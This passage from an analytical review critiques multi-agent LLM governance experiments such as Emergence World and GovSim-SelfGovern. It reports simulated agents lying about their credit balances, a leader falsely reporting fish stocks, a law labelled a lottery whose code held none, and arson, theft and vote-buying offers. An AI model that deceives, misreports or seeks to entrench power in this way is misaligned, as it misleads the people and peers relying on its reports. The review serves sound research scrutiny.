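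In the reported results, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They caught 16.7% more than groups under permanent leaders and survived 35.5% longer. The gains over leaderless groups look too high, because a simple average of the results for the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction gives about 43% for catch and 58% for survival time.

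The results for GPT-4o groups with instructions to be honest show where the advantage over permanent leaders comes from.

| Leader | Total catch in tons | Months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, average of four types | 167.2 | 3.8 |
| Permanent and prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Permanent and competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |

The average for permanent leaders includes the competitive one, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first month. Without it, the average would be about 189 tons, more than the elected groups caught. In seven of the eight combinations, groups with a permanent prosocial leader caught more than the elected groups did on average. Elections therefore work better than picking a leader's character at random, mainly because they avoid competitive leaders, but no better than appointing a leader already known to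 be prosocial. In practice nobody may know a leader's character in advance, which is a fair reason to hold elections.

The comparison with leaderless groups has a more serious flaw. Leaderless groups contain only ordinary fishers, whereas half the agents in an elected group are candidates with assigned attitudes. Some of these candidates are altruists that catch very little whether or not they win, which may be part of the reason the lake lasts longer. A fairer comparison would keep the same eight agents and remove the election.

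Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none. Individualistic candidates did well in some Gemini groups, particularly when the prompt allowed deception. The choice was usually easy, though. One individualistic candidate listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as the first principle of its agenda and planned to divide the other fishers so that they could not unite against it. Rejecting this candidate takes less judgement than spotting one that hides its intentions.

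Agents choosing a leader may not look for a strong one. In *ais finetune their own leader a barking simpleton* (2026), newer agents in the AI Village had to train their own leader. GPT-5.5 defined the job as little more than delegating tasks, and Opus 4.7 suggested using a model so small that it could hardly operate the Village's software.

The lake's leaders also have no power to bind anyone. They promise quotas, fines and suspensions in their agendas, but the program has no action for imposing them, and each agent decides privately how much to catch. Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. A leader has to rely on persuasion, though opening the discussion and reporting the catches gives it some influence over what the others believe. One competitive leader, with permission to deceive, reported that 56 tons of fish remained after a month in which the agents had tried to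 take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The experiment therefore shows whom agents choose to advise them, not whom they choose to govern them in the sense used so far. They might vote differently if the leader could fine them.

### Agents that represent people

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 Stanford class in which AI agents acted as legislators while the students they represented watched. Thirty students each trained an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to vote as they would on proposals put to company shareholders. In a first test, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

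The agents then entered a legislature with 100 tokens each and voted on three divisive proposals. They could make speeches and buy or sell votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the program forced it to vote as agreed, so agents could not break their promises as they had in the Hierarchical Game. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, and the student approved. Many others wasted their tokens by bribing agents that already agreed with them.

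Another agent voted against its student on all three proposals without giving a clear reason. This may have been ordinary error rather than a representative ignoring its instructions. An agent that gets each vote wrong 38% of the time, independently, will get all three wrong about 5% of the time, so thirty agents would produce one or two such cases on average. A third student's agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had taught it her views but not how strongly she held them.

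The students had no vote and could not overrule or replace an agent during the session, though they could read its reasoning as it went wrong.

### Incumbents with power over the vote

The harder test of an elected agent is what it does when it can interfere with the next election. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Its simulated country had 17 agents, including a prime minister and four legislators, and went through ten legislative sessions with a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scanned everything the agents wrote for self-serving language, such as proposals to rig the rules against the opposition or suspend civil liberties, and combined the results into a "Power-Preservation Index".

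The index was 1.85 with weak rules and open debate. It fell to 0.92 when the agents had a charter of principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. But the charter was a set of instructions in the prompts of the agents in power, such as to include minorities and put public welfare first. Agents that follow instructions would write differently even if the charter did not limit them. The researchers had also given the agents traumas, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters", and an agent playing such a character will talk about power. The index also measures only talk, since no agent could postpone or rig a vote.

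A small version of the problem came up by accident in the AI Village. The day after DeepSeek-V3.2 won, the screen still showed the instruction to elect a leader. GPT-5.1 ruled that the term lasted a week, so the agents skipped the vote. This was a sensible interpretation, because the original instruction was to elect someone to choose "this week's goal". DeepSeek won again three days later by nine votes to none. Still, the length of the term depended on one agent's interpretation of an ambiguous rule, and a less popular leader could have used that interpretation to avoid a vote.

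No published experiment seems to have given an elected agent the power to delay, cancel or rig a vote. The Hierarchical Game would need only one more action to do this, such as letting the manager postpone the next election by five rounds. The salary would make a postponement worth 25 tokens to a manager that expected to lose. But managers in that game hardly ever lose, so most would have no reason to use the power, and leaving it unused would look like restraint. The test needs incumbents that are in real danger of losing and have not been told to maximise their earnings.

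## The constitutions and rights that agents write

The agents in Emergence World, a simulated town, could rewrite any part of their constitution if seven of the ten agreed. That included the voting rules, which the manager in the Hierarchical Game could not change. The New York company Emergence AI ran five copies of the town in the spring of 2026, each for 15 days. In four of them, all the agents ran on one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the four models. Every copy had the same ten characters, professions, map and starting rules.

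Fifteen days is long for this kind of work. In 2024 the company Altera ran Project Sid, in which agents in the video game Minecraft voted on tax rules. Akkil and colleagues say that simulation lasted four hours. Votes in Emergence World also had serious consequences, since a successful proposal could redistribute credits, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

### Ten citizens and no ruler

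The Claude town had ten separate agents that ran on the same model, each with its own memory. No single agent was in charge, and none could give another an order. Some press accounts instead gave the impression that each model had been a ruler. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described each simulation as "governed by a different AI". Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, wrote that the company gave each model "control over simulated cities".

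The results therefore show how a model behaves as one of ten citizens, which may not predict how it would behave as mayor. In SovSim, GPT-5's groups always preserved their shared pool when the members were equals, but lost it every time they had a king.

Riethmüller also says the GPT-5-mini town passed two laws. Akkil and colleagues record proposals there but no votes, so the agents cannot have passed any.

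The agents in these towns did not invent democracy either, since the town hall, the ballots and the 70% threshold were all in place before any agent acted.

Each agent in the town has energy that falls constantly, and it dies when it has none left. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Agents start with three credits each and can earn more at regular contests, where they present their recent achievements and vote on which of their peers deserves a grant. They can also ask for credits or steal them. Agents have a second gauge, influence, which they can refill by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or asserting themselves physically. Violence can therefore raise an agent's influence, even though the prompt labels it as criminal.

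### The constitution the agents started with

The designers wrote five articles:

1. The constitution "is not final". An amendment needs the votes of 70% of all agents, and the proposer automatically counts as a yes.
2. Every agent must vote, use the public noticeboard and take part in the grant contests. "Expression is mandatory; conformity is not."
3. Equality is "not an inherent right, but a status maintained through active contribution". Agents without tangible results lose their say over resources.
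4. Agents may rename or redefine themselves but remain responsible for what they did before.
5. Agents earn credits by contributing to the city, and they must link evidence to every grant pitch.

This constitution is mostly a list of duties. Article 2 makes silence a breach of civic duty, but Article 3 permits it. The bans on violence, theft and arson appear instead in the prompt and in the descriptions of the tools agents would use to commit those crimes. No article creates an office or protects a member against the majority.

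Under the 70% rule, any seven of ten agents can pass a proposal, so any four can block one. The rule becomes stricter as agents die. If the dead no longer count, 70% of three survivors is 2.1 votes, so all three must agree. Nothing protects the rule itself, so seven of the ten agents could vote to lower the threshold.

The residents thus shared authority at the third level, over who rules and how rules are made. Seven of them could have written a mayor for life, or a right to a minimum number of credits, into the constitution. The lack of a mayor is therefore more informative than the lack of elections on the warden's lake, where the program accepted only quotas. But it is still weak evidence that the agents disliked rulers, because none of them had a particular reason to want one.

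### From proposal to law

On the first day in the Claude town, an agent named Flora submitted a proposal titled "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". Agents submit proposals at the town hall by filling in a title, a description and a category.

The Town Hall Administrator, a language model that belongs to the platform and is invisible to residents, then checks each proposal for clarity and duplication, sends questions back to the proposer if necessary, and tracks the proposal's status. Residents can comment on the text and vote on it, and the proposer can revise it. Flora's tax passed with seven votes, including Flora's automatic one.

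The administrator then executes the result. It can amend the constitution, change important settings of the simulation, and create or remove agents. It can also register new software tools, so some laws run as code. Akkil and colleagues say it acts only in response to proposals, but its powers exceed those of any resident. It is a governing role of sorts, which the designers made unavailable to residents.

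The town's records list the inaction tax as "implemented", but it is less clear whether anyone paid it. Akkil and colleagues do not report any revenue from it, and they caution that counting articles does not show whether agents obeyed them. By the end, credits were spread fairly unevenly. On the Gini scale, where 0 means all agents have the same amount and 1 means one agent has everything, the Claude town scored 0.48 and the Gemini town 0.51, a very small difference for towns of ten agents.

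The mixed town's records sometimes listed proposals as implemented when they had not been. Its agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, a "Metabolic Auditor", and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to the newcomer. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed, but whoever made the claim may have been relying on the town's records.

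Enforcing the law also depends on the residents. A victim can file a complaint at the police station, which creates a record, and agents can vote at the town hall to sanction someone. None of the ten characters is a judge or a police officer.

The Grok town's Flora had the same role description and also set out to make an unproductive agent pay, but it stole from the agent instead of drafting a law as the other Flora had. About an hour after the first punch, it threatened an agent called Anchor with the words "tax evaders pay first", and five minutes later it stole Anchor's credits. The Grok town never added a tax, or anything else, to its constitution.

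### Laws, crimes and survivors

| Town | Voting | New articles | Crimes | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | Most votes of any town, roughly 55% in favour | 15 | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Grok | A few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

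The crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The totals come from the blog post in which Akkil and colleagues first announced the results, and they don't always match the later paper. The post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The post also puts approval in the mixed and Grok towns between 55% and 85%, while the paper places the mixed town near or below the bottom of that range and describes Grok's approval as high.

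The Claude town was peaceful and had many laws, but the model seems to explain its agents' low crime rate better than the constitution does. The agents committed no crimes even on the first day, when they had only just begun to legislate. The two Claude agents in the mixed town lived under different laws and among much more violent neighbours, and they committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three against the mixed town's Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice.

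In the Gemini town, crimes kept accumulating until the last day even though the agents added 12 articles to their laws. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest in the paper that the population may have developed some restraint, but their earlier post points to a simpler explanation: seven of the ten agents had died.

Crime does not explain survival very well either. The Grok town averaged about 46 crimes a day before it died out on about the fourth day, and the Gemini town averaged about the same over the full 15 days without losing anyone. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died within a week because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. Agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so a town needs residents that reliably earn credits and recharge, which theft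 can make harder.

### What the articles say

The three towns that amended their constitutions added 59 articles in total. Akkil and colleagues name only a few of the new measures and do not print their text, but the names fit the four kinds of rule below fairly well.

| Kind of rule | In the designers' five articles | Among the measures that the agents passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Vote, speak up, produce measurable results | Inaction tax; accountability for wagers; testable research claims; upkeep of the town's archive |
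| Procedures | The 70% rule; evidence for grant pitches | "Earned Trust Scores"; a credit-exchange market; a welcome protocol for newcomers |
| Protections for members | Freedom to change one's identity and to disagree | None named |
| Limits on office-holders | None | None named |

The named measures don't limit office-holders because there were none to limit. They also lack protections for agents, who need credits to stay alive. A tax on "stagnant" agents could therefore kill one of them, and the risk depends heavily on who decides which agents are stagnant. A minimum balance exempt from the tax would have been an obvious safeguard. Some town may have adopted one, since the named measures are a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample of the 59 articles.

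The designers' text may also have steered the agents towards writing duties. A language model usually continues in the style of what it has read, so an agent that extends a constitution in which equality has to be earned is likely to add similar provisions. Researchers could test how much the starting text matters by giving one town a short bill of rights and another no text at all.

Much of the content also came from the role descriptions. Akkil and colleagues write that the Claude agents "spontaneously" proposed twelve measures on the first day. Nobody dictated those measures, but Flora's role was to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution", and its ultimate goal was an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. A tax on inaction directly serves that goal. Kade's role was to wager its resources, bet publicly on predictions and propose controversial laws, and the town adopted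 rules on accountability for wagers. The rule that research claims must be testable closely resembles Article 3, which already required proof for any claim of progress or discovery.

However, all five towns had the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain why the towns differed. In Flora, which ran on GPT-5-mini, nobody voted on anything. The designers largely supplied the subjects of the laws, but whether a town passed any depended on the model it ran on.

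### Reading a 98% approval rate

Akkil and colleagues consider an approval rate between 55% and 85% healthy and anything higher a sign that agents are approving proposals without much scrutiny. They set these thresholds themselves, and a rate of 98% could have other causes.

The approval rate also hides some opposition, because an agent could help to stop a proposal by staying away from the town hall, which would not lower the rate. About 7 of the Claude town's 332 votes were against. Defeating a proposal takes four opposing votes, so these could have defeated two proposals at most. The roughly 325 votes in favour were enough to pass only 54 of the 58 proposals at six votes each, if the total leaves out the proposers' automatic votes. At least four proposals therefore failed or were still open at the end, and at least two of those attracted too few votes.

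The agents may have agreed with one another. They ran on the same model and read nearly the same prompt, so a proposal that seemed sensible to its author would probably seem sensible to the rest. For example, few Claude agents would be likely to object to a rule that research claims must be testable.

The agents may also have deferred to their peers, accepting rules that others wanted but they would not have chosen themselves. Or they may have traded favours without saying so, since every accepted proposal raised its author's influence and each agent might need votes later.

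If the agents were rubber-stamping proposals, they did so against their prompt, which included an instruction to weigh the pros and cons of each proposal and the warning "do not simply vote 'for' everything".

The approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. El Salvador's vote for indefinite presidential re-election had 95% approval, and few people would say that was because the proposal was uncontroversial.

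A researcher could learn more by planting a bad proposal, such as having Flora ask for the sole power to set taxes and an end to the 70% rule. If the Claude agents voted it down, that would suggest that they usually approve proposals because they agree with them. If they gave it the usual six votes, one agent would have removed the town's main check through a lawful vote, which is how executive aggrandizement typically proceeds.

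A harder test would be whether a ruler that can already amend the constitution alone gives up any of that power. SovSim's kings could not make rules, and no resident of Emergence World could make one without six others.

### Fraud in the town without crime

The Claude town had no punches, thefts or fires, but it had more confirmed deception than any other town. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to screen all 70,489 logged actions in the five towns for lies, then checked each flagged action against the record of credits, votes and other events. They confirmed 18 cases of fraud in the Claude town, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

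Agents usually tricked others by begging. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and ask each of them for one credit, although the ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. The others had some information about its balance, because each agent's prompt showed roughly how many credits the other residents had.

The ranking exaggerates how unusual the Claude agents were. A lie told to five agents counts as five cases, and all 29 of the Claude town's flagged actions came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also lived much longer than Grok's, and both towns had roughly one confirmed fraud per day.

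The screening model flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so a one-week experiment would have found no crime or deceit there.

It is unclear whether the frauds broke any rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions in their setup, but they also count it as a "soft violation", a term they define as covering only acts that no explicit rule forbids. The prompt passages and tool descriptions they print ban violence, theft and arson, but not deception. The Claude town's own honesty standard applied to research claims, not to pleas for credits.

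One of the town's laws may have encouraged lying. The other 11 flagged actions belonged to two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the population would react. Akkil and colleagues note that the town's falsifiability articles rewarded such tests. The role descriptions also encouraged them, as several characters had the job of running social experiments. Akkil and colleagues left these 11 actions out of the 18 because it is debatable whether an openly declared experiment counts as a violation.

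Most attempts at corruption went no further than offers. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers to pay one agent to harm or pressure another. Across all the towns, Akkil and colleagues count two completed vote purchases and no completed bribes. Even that count may be too high. In the Grok town, two agents voted for each other's proposals, but no credits changed hands. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote but declared that "the Signal is not for sale" and sent them back.

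The count could also be too low, because it covers only votes for the buyer's own proposal and excludes payments for support on an ally's proposal. Still, far more deals were offered than completed, and most vote-buying deals in the Hierarchical Game also failed. Flora's role description again explains some of the offers, since it advised lobbying other agents face to face before votes and using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals".

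The audit shows why researchers should not rely on a language model's judgement alone. It confirmed only 12 of the 28 actions that the screening model had flagged as deceptive in the mixed town. The model had classed some true accusations of theft and arson as fabrications and, in four cases, a Claude agent's honest offer to pay for a vote as a lie. The model also belonged to the Gemini family, which may have led it to flag fewer actions in the Gemini town.

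### How much weight the towns can bear

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but give results from only one run per town, which they chose as representative. They report that the general outcome stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, but they don't give the range. It seems safe to say that the Claude agents legislated a great deal and the GPT-5-mini agents did not, but we can't tell whether another Claude town would add 32 articles or 15.

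The models were also among the cheaper ones available at the time, because running ten agents for 15 days with more than 120 tools is expensive. The Grok model was a version without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger agents might have avoided the early deaths that ended lawmaking in two of the five towns.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *break my instrument before i run it*, raises a different objection. It argues that if designers give agents a tool for burning buildings and describe it as suitable for characters driven to destruction, the agents will set fires and the fires will make headlines, but it will be hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the actions it was offered. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools on purpose, to create moral dilemmas. The objection also applies to the constitutions, because agents that have a town hall, a duty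 to vote and a first article about amendments can be expected to produce amendments. It is weaker against comparisons between the towns, since the Claude agents had the same arson tool and never used it.

A second season began on 29 June 2026. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral have joined the original four families and that the designers now stage unexpected events. According to Akkil and colleagues, the project's public repository had earlier announced more capable models for this season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok. The characters and their roles have not changed, so if Flora proposes another inaction tax, it will again be following its assigned role.

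## Laws written as code, and votes to remove members

In Emergence World, a language model at the town hall carried out the laws residents passed, and the records sometimes listed a law as implemented when nothing had happened. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, agents instead write each law as a short Python program, which can even expel a member. Once a majority has voted for a law, the software runs it every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

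Rehm's simulation is called GovSim-SelfGovern, and it adds a legislature to the fishing lake that Piatti and colleagues built without one.

### One law from draft to enforcement

Five agents, all running on the same model, share the lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 tons of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those don't cover the shortfall, it starves and leaves the game permanently. After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law.

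In round 5 of a run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the lake badly depleted, an agent named Luke proposed an "emergency population cap". In the code, Luke described the law as a fair lottery to decide who stayed when the stock was critically low.

The software first ran the law on a copy of the lake. If a law breaks the simulation's rules, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. Luke's law passed the test. The agents then saw the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary by the same model and a list of effects, but not the code. The listed effects were that Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke would leave the game.

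The law passed by three votes to two. All three votes in favour came from agents it expelled, so John, the only agent it did not expel, must have voted against it.

The code ranked agents by their time in the game and contained no lottery. All five had started together, and Python's sort keeps tied items in their existing order, so the place went to whichever agent the program listed first. The law was also harsher than it needed to be. It applied when the stock fell below 28 tons, set aside 14 and allowed one agent for every 7 tons left, with a minimum of one. At that lake's size, this always leaves exactly one agent, although a healthy lake of the same size could feed four. John fished alone to the end, and no agent starved.

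### What a law may change

A law can set the following:

- each agent's catch limit
- the penalty rate, which is the share of any catch above the limit that an agent forfeits
- each agent's savings account
- the shared treasury
- the maximum number of agents
- whether an agent is still in the group

A law cannot change the fish stock, the size of the lake, past catches or the 7 tons that each agent needs. It can move resources between accounts and the treasury but cannot create any or put the treasury into debt. At least one agent must remain. The software also rejects any catch limit that would leave an agent with less than 7 tons, counting its savings, so a majority can expel a member but cannot starve it through catch limits.

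The agents also cannot change the voting rule, so most of what they do is ordinary rule-making, the second level of authority. Expulsion is the exception because an expelled agent no longer votes. Three agents could expel the other two and hold every remaining vote.

### Three lakes

As in the original GovSim, the agents can take half the fish in a full lake every round without reducing the stock. Five agents need 35 tons per round, or 420 over the whole game.

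| | Abundance | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in tons | 100 throughout | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls from 100 to 56 |
| Half of capacity at the end | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Half of capacity, added up over 12 rounds | 600 | 420 | 379.5 |

Capacity falls by at most 15 tons per round. Under duress, the lake provides 50, 42.5 and 35 tons in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of exactly 420 tons. The group can survive if it saves the early surplus, but it has no margin for error.

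Rehm designed the fatal scarcity version so that fishing alone could not support all five agents. The same calculation gives a shortfall of about 40 tons. Four agents need only 336 tons, so expelling one early would leave enough for the others.

A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if members are expelled. Rehm calls this measure "intact-community survival", but Luke's group succeeded by it with one member left.

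### Whether legislating helped

Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition, so each percentage below comes from 40 runs. The models were mostly smaller or older ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Qwen family.

Under abundance, 52.5% of groups succeeded when they could only talk, and 75.0% when they could also legislate. A paired test gives a p-value of .035, but this was one of six such comparisons. If there were no real effects, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 19% of the time. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value is .211. Legislating plausibly helped, but the experiment does not establish that it did. Results also differed by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

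Making laws had no clear effect under scarcity. Under duress, two groups out of 40 succeeded with laws and two without. Under fatal scarcity, only Luke's group succeeded with laws, and no group succeeded without them.

### Bills that agents wrote and voted down

Across the three lakes, the agents put 2,171 valid proposals to a vote and passed about a quarter of them.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
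|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion in a future crisis, with no victim named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck, because agents draft laws that would save the group and then reject them. This is only partly convincing. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills with named victims would have expelled at least two agents. An overfished lake may need cuts that deep, but voters had good reason to refuse them in a healthier one. Under abundance, when nobody needed to leave, voters rejected all but two of the 91 such bills proposed.

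Under fatal scarcity, agents supported expulsion bills only 6% of the time when the bill would expel them and only 18% of the time when it would spare them, so self-protection can't be the whole explanation for the low support.

Delay probably mattered too. All seven groups that first expelled someone in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm points out, though, that groups healthy enough to legislate early might have survived anyway.

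Of 701 expulsion bills, 689 had code that selected agents by a general rule, such as time in the game or place in the list, rather than by name. The test run then showed whom the rule would expel. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own bills 66% of the time when the rule would expel only others, and 19% of the time when it would expel them. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that people find it easier to agree on a rule before they know how it will affect them.

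### Expelling someone now or later

Some bills would expel an agent only if the lake's stock fell below a certain level. If the stock was still above that level, the test run removed nobody, so the ballot didn't name anyone to be expelled. Rehm tested whether this made such bills easier to pass by editing one from a live game and having all eight models vote on the versions in 2,400 separate ballots.

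When the bill would expel an agent immediately and the ballot named that agent, 8.3% voted yes. When the expulsion would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, and the ballot named nobody, 54.7% voted yes. Each bill also had a comparison version that raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it, which 60.1% supported in the immediate case and 63.0% in the deferred case. Including an expulsion therefore reduced support by about 52 percentage points when it was immediate and 8 when it was deferred.

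Two-thirds of those who voted on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed the clause. When Rehm showed them the full code instead of a summary, support fell for both versions, but the gap remained wide, at 35.4% against 4.2%.

A follow-up separated the timing from the naming.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expulsion | 15.0% | 9.3% |
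| Deferred expulsion | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing affected support for removal more than naming did. Naming the agent to be removed cut support for deferred removal from 53.8% to 15.3% when that agent was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was a peer.

However, a deferred expulsion, unlike an immediate one, may never happen. In the live games, agents enacted 31 expulsion laws that named a victim, and 28 of these were in runs that went on to remove someone, compared with 24 of 66 deferred laws. A voter can therefore support an emergency clause and oppose expelling someone today without being inconsistent.

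### Consent and protection from the majority

Agents can vote for a law that later expels them. In a run on Qwen 3.5 122B, all five agents voted in round 3 for a law whose test run listed every member as active. The law recalculated membership each round, and two rounds later it expelled four of them without a second vote, because enacted laws run automatically.

In Rehm's replayed ballots, agents approved their own deferred removal as readily as a peer's, although a careful reader could have worked out who was at risk from the figures for each agent's last catch. The agents apparently accepted a general rule without checking what it would do to them. Following Buchanan and Tullock, one could argue that the vote was fair because nobody knew whom the law would affect, but that argument assumes that voters have considered that it might affect them.

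Because the laws are code, the software could test every bill on both the current lake and a nearly empty one, and show voters both results. It could also require a second vote before an expulsion takes effect. Either change would help voters better understand what they are agreeing to.

Neither would give the minority a right. Three agents could still expel two, and only the voters' reluctance would protect the minority. A higher threshold would help, but it would also have blocked Luke's law, the only expulsion law that brought a group through fatal scarcity under ordinary majority voting. Luke's law had three votes out of five, and the 70% rule in the town that Akkil and colleagues built would require four.

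Groups whose agents run on several models may need stronger protection against removal. In the Exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents from several model families had to vote out their peers one by one, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. When the agents could see one another's model families, they formed voting blocs that largely matched the family labels. The match scored between 0.55 and 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It stayed strong when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, and it nearly vanished without labels. The game did not reward voting by label. The score measures agreement in voting and does not show which agents were removed, but a two-thirds rule might not protect a small family from a large one that votes together.

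Exclusion can also be much milder. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), participants in a public goods game can pass on gossip about one another and then vote anonymously to exclude one player for a single round, after which that player can return and behave better. By contrast, the expulsion laws that Rehm quotes can remove an agent because fish are scarce, even if it has broken no rule.

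### Rule by one agent

In one variant of the fatal-scarcity game, a single agent, which Rehm calls the dictator, could enact laws without a vote. Two other variants kept the majority vote, but one gave the agents extended reasoning and the other gave them a treasury that started with 100 tons.

| Version of the game | Expulsion bills enacted | Runs without starvation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 of 147 | 2.5% |
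| Dictator | 32 of 32 | 15.0% |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 47 of 156 | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, stocked treasury | 5 of 49 | 27.5% |

Every expulsion bill took effect under a dictator because it didn't need to pass a vote. But only six of the 40 runs succeeded, four on Qwen 3.5 122B and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement over ordinary majority voting could be due to chance (p = .062). Dictators on three of the eight models never proposed an expulsion.

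The dictators also made fewer laws: 3.3 per run, compared with 3.7 under majority voting and 10.6 with extended reasoning. The weak result may therefore be due to too little lawmaking rather than concentrated power. Rehm suggests testing a dictator with extended reasoning to separate these explanations.

The main text and appendices do not explain how the simulation picks the dictator, but they do show that the software blocks its expulsion. The dictator therefore could not sacrifice itself, and it had no action for handing back its power. Its continued rule is not evidence that it seized power or refused to give it up.

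It is also unclear whether dictators favoured themselves, because Rehm does not compare their catches, savings or limits with those of the other agents. Total catches were slightly more unequal under dictators than under majority voting (a Gini coefficient of 0.11 against 0.09), but the difference is well within the margin of error. The coefficient also doesn't show which agents caught more, and it rises when expelled agents stop fishing.

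Qwen 3.5 122B's dictators look the most suspicious because only 1.8 agents remained on average at the end of their runs, although a healthy lake could have fed four. In four of the five runs nobody starved, so every loss was an expulsion. A ruler that cannot lose its own place has less reason to avoid expelling many others. But Luke's law cut the group just as deeply and expelled Luke too, so poor arithmetic or a depleted lake would explain the expulsions equally well.

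Groups with extended reasoning and groups with the treasury had the same success rate, but all eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had expelled someone, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five members. Agents with the treasury still had to pass laws to pay the money out, but expulsions fell from 23% of proposals to 6%. If success meant keeping everyone fed, the success rate would be 25% with the treasury and zero with extended reasoning. These agents needed a reserve that made expulsion unnecessary more than they needed a ruler who could force an expulsion through.

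### Voting on one's own removal

In a test outside the live game, Rehm also measured how willing agents were to expel themselves or others. Each of 5,760 ballots presented the same short law, which would expel either the voter or a peer. When the law would expel the voter, support rose with scarcity, from 4% under abundance to 8% under duress and 34% under fatal scarcity. Rehm then repeated the vote with different notes at the start of the prompt.

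| Note | Yes to removing a peer | Yes to own removal | Yes to own removal, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The removed agent leaves unharmed | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

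Rehm found self-removal rates of 2.5% and 91% under two opposite notes, each a paragraph long, and 33.8% with neither note. The abstract wrongly attributes the difference between 2.5% and 91% to a single sentence. The community note praised sacrifice, endorsed expulsion and promised that the group's survival would reward it. The self-interest note included the instruction to "prioritize your own survival above any collective claim about the greater good".

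An agent that votes in line with either note may simply be following the prompt. Rehm acknowledges that the community note mixes several influences and treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Under abundance, where a sacrifice would save nobody, the two notes made almost no difference to self-removal.

Agents' moral concern was a poor predictor of how they voted. They reported seeing an ethical downside on more than 90% of ballots under every note, including the notes that produced the most and the fewest expulsions.

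### What due process changed

The due-process note allowed expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. It lowered support for removing a peer by about 28 points, compared with 10 for the news that the peer would not survive long. Rehm presents this as a sign that procedure deters agents more than a peer's possible death does.

But the bill met none of the note's conditions, so an agent that voted no was applying a rule it had just read. The note about the peer's death did not forbid anything. The 22.5% of ballots that favoured expulsion despite the rule are more worrying.

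Extended reasoning seems to have made agents more attentive to the rule. Under fatal scarcity, it raised approval from 34 to 53 of 70 ballots without the due-process note, but lowered it from 30 to 18 with the note. The drop alone could be chance, but the contrast between the two changes is too large to dismiss easily.

This is deference to a rule the experimenter supplied, since no fellow agent had proposed it or voted for it. The agents in the live games could hardly have written the same protection into law, because their code could read an agent's catches but had no record of complaints or warnings to check.

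### Whether models have fixed political values

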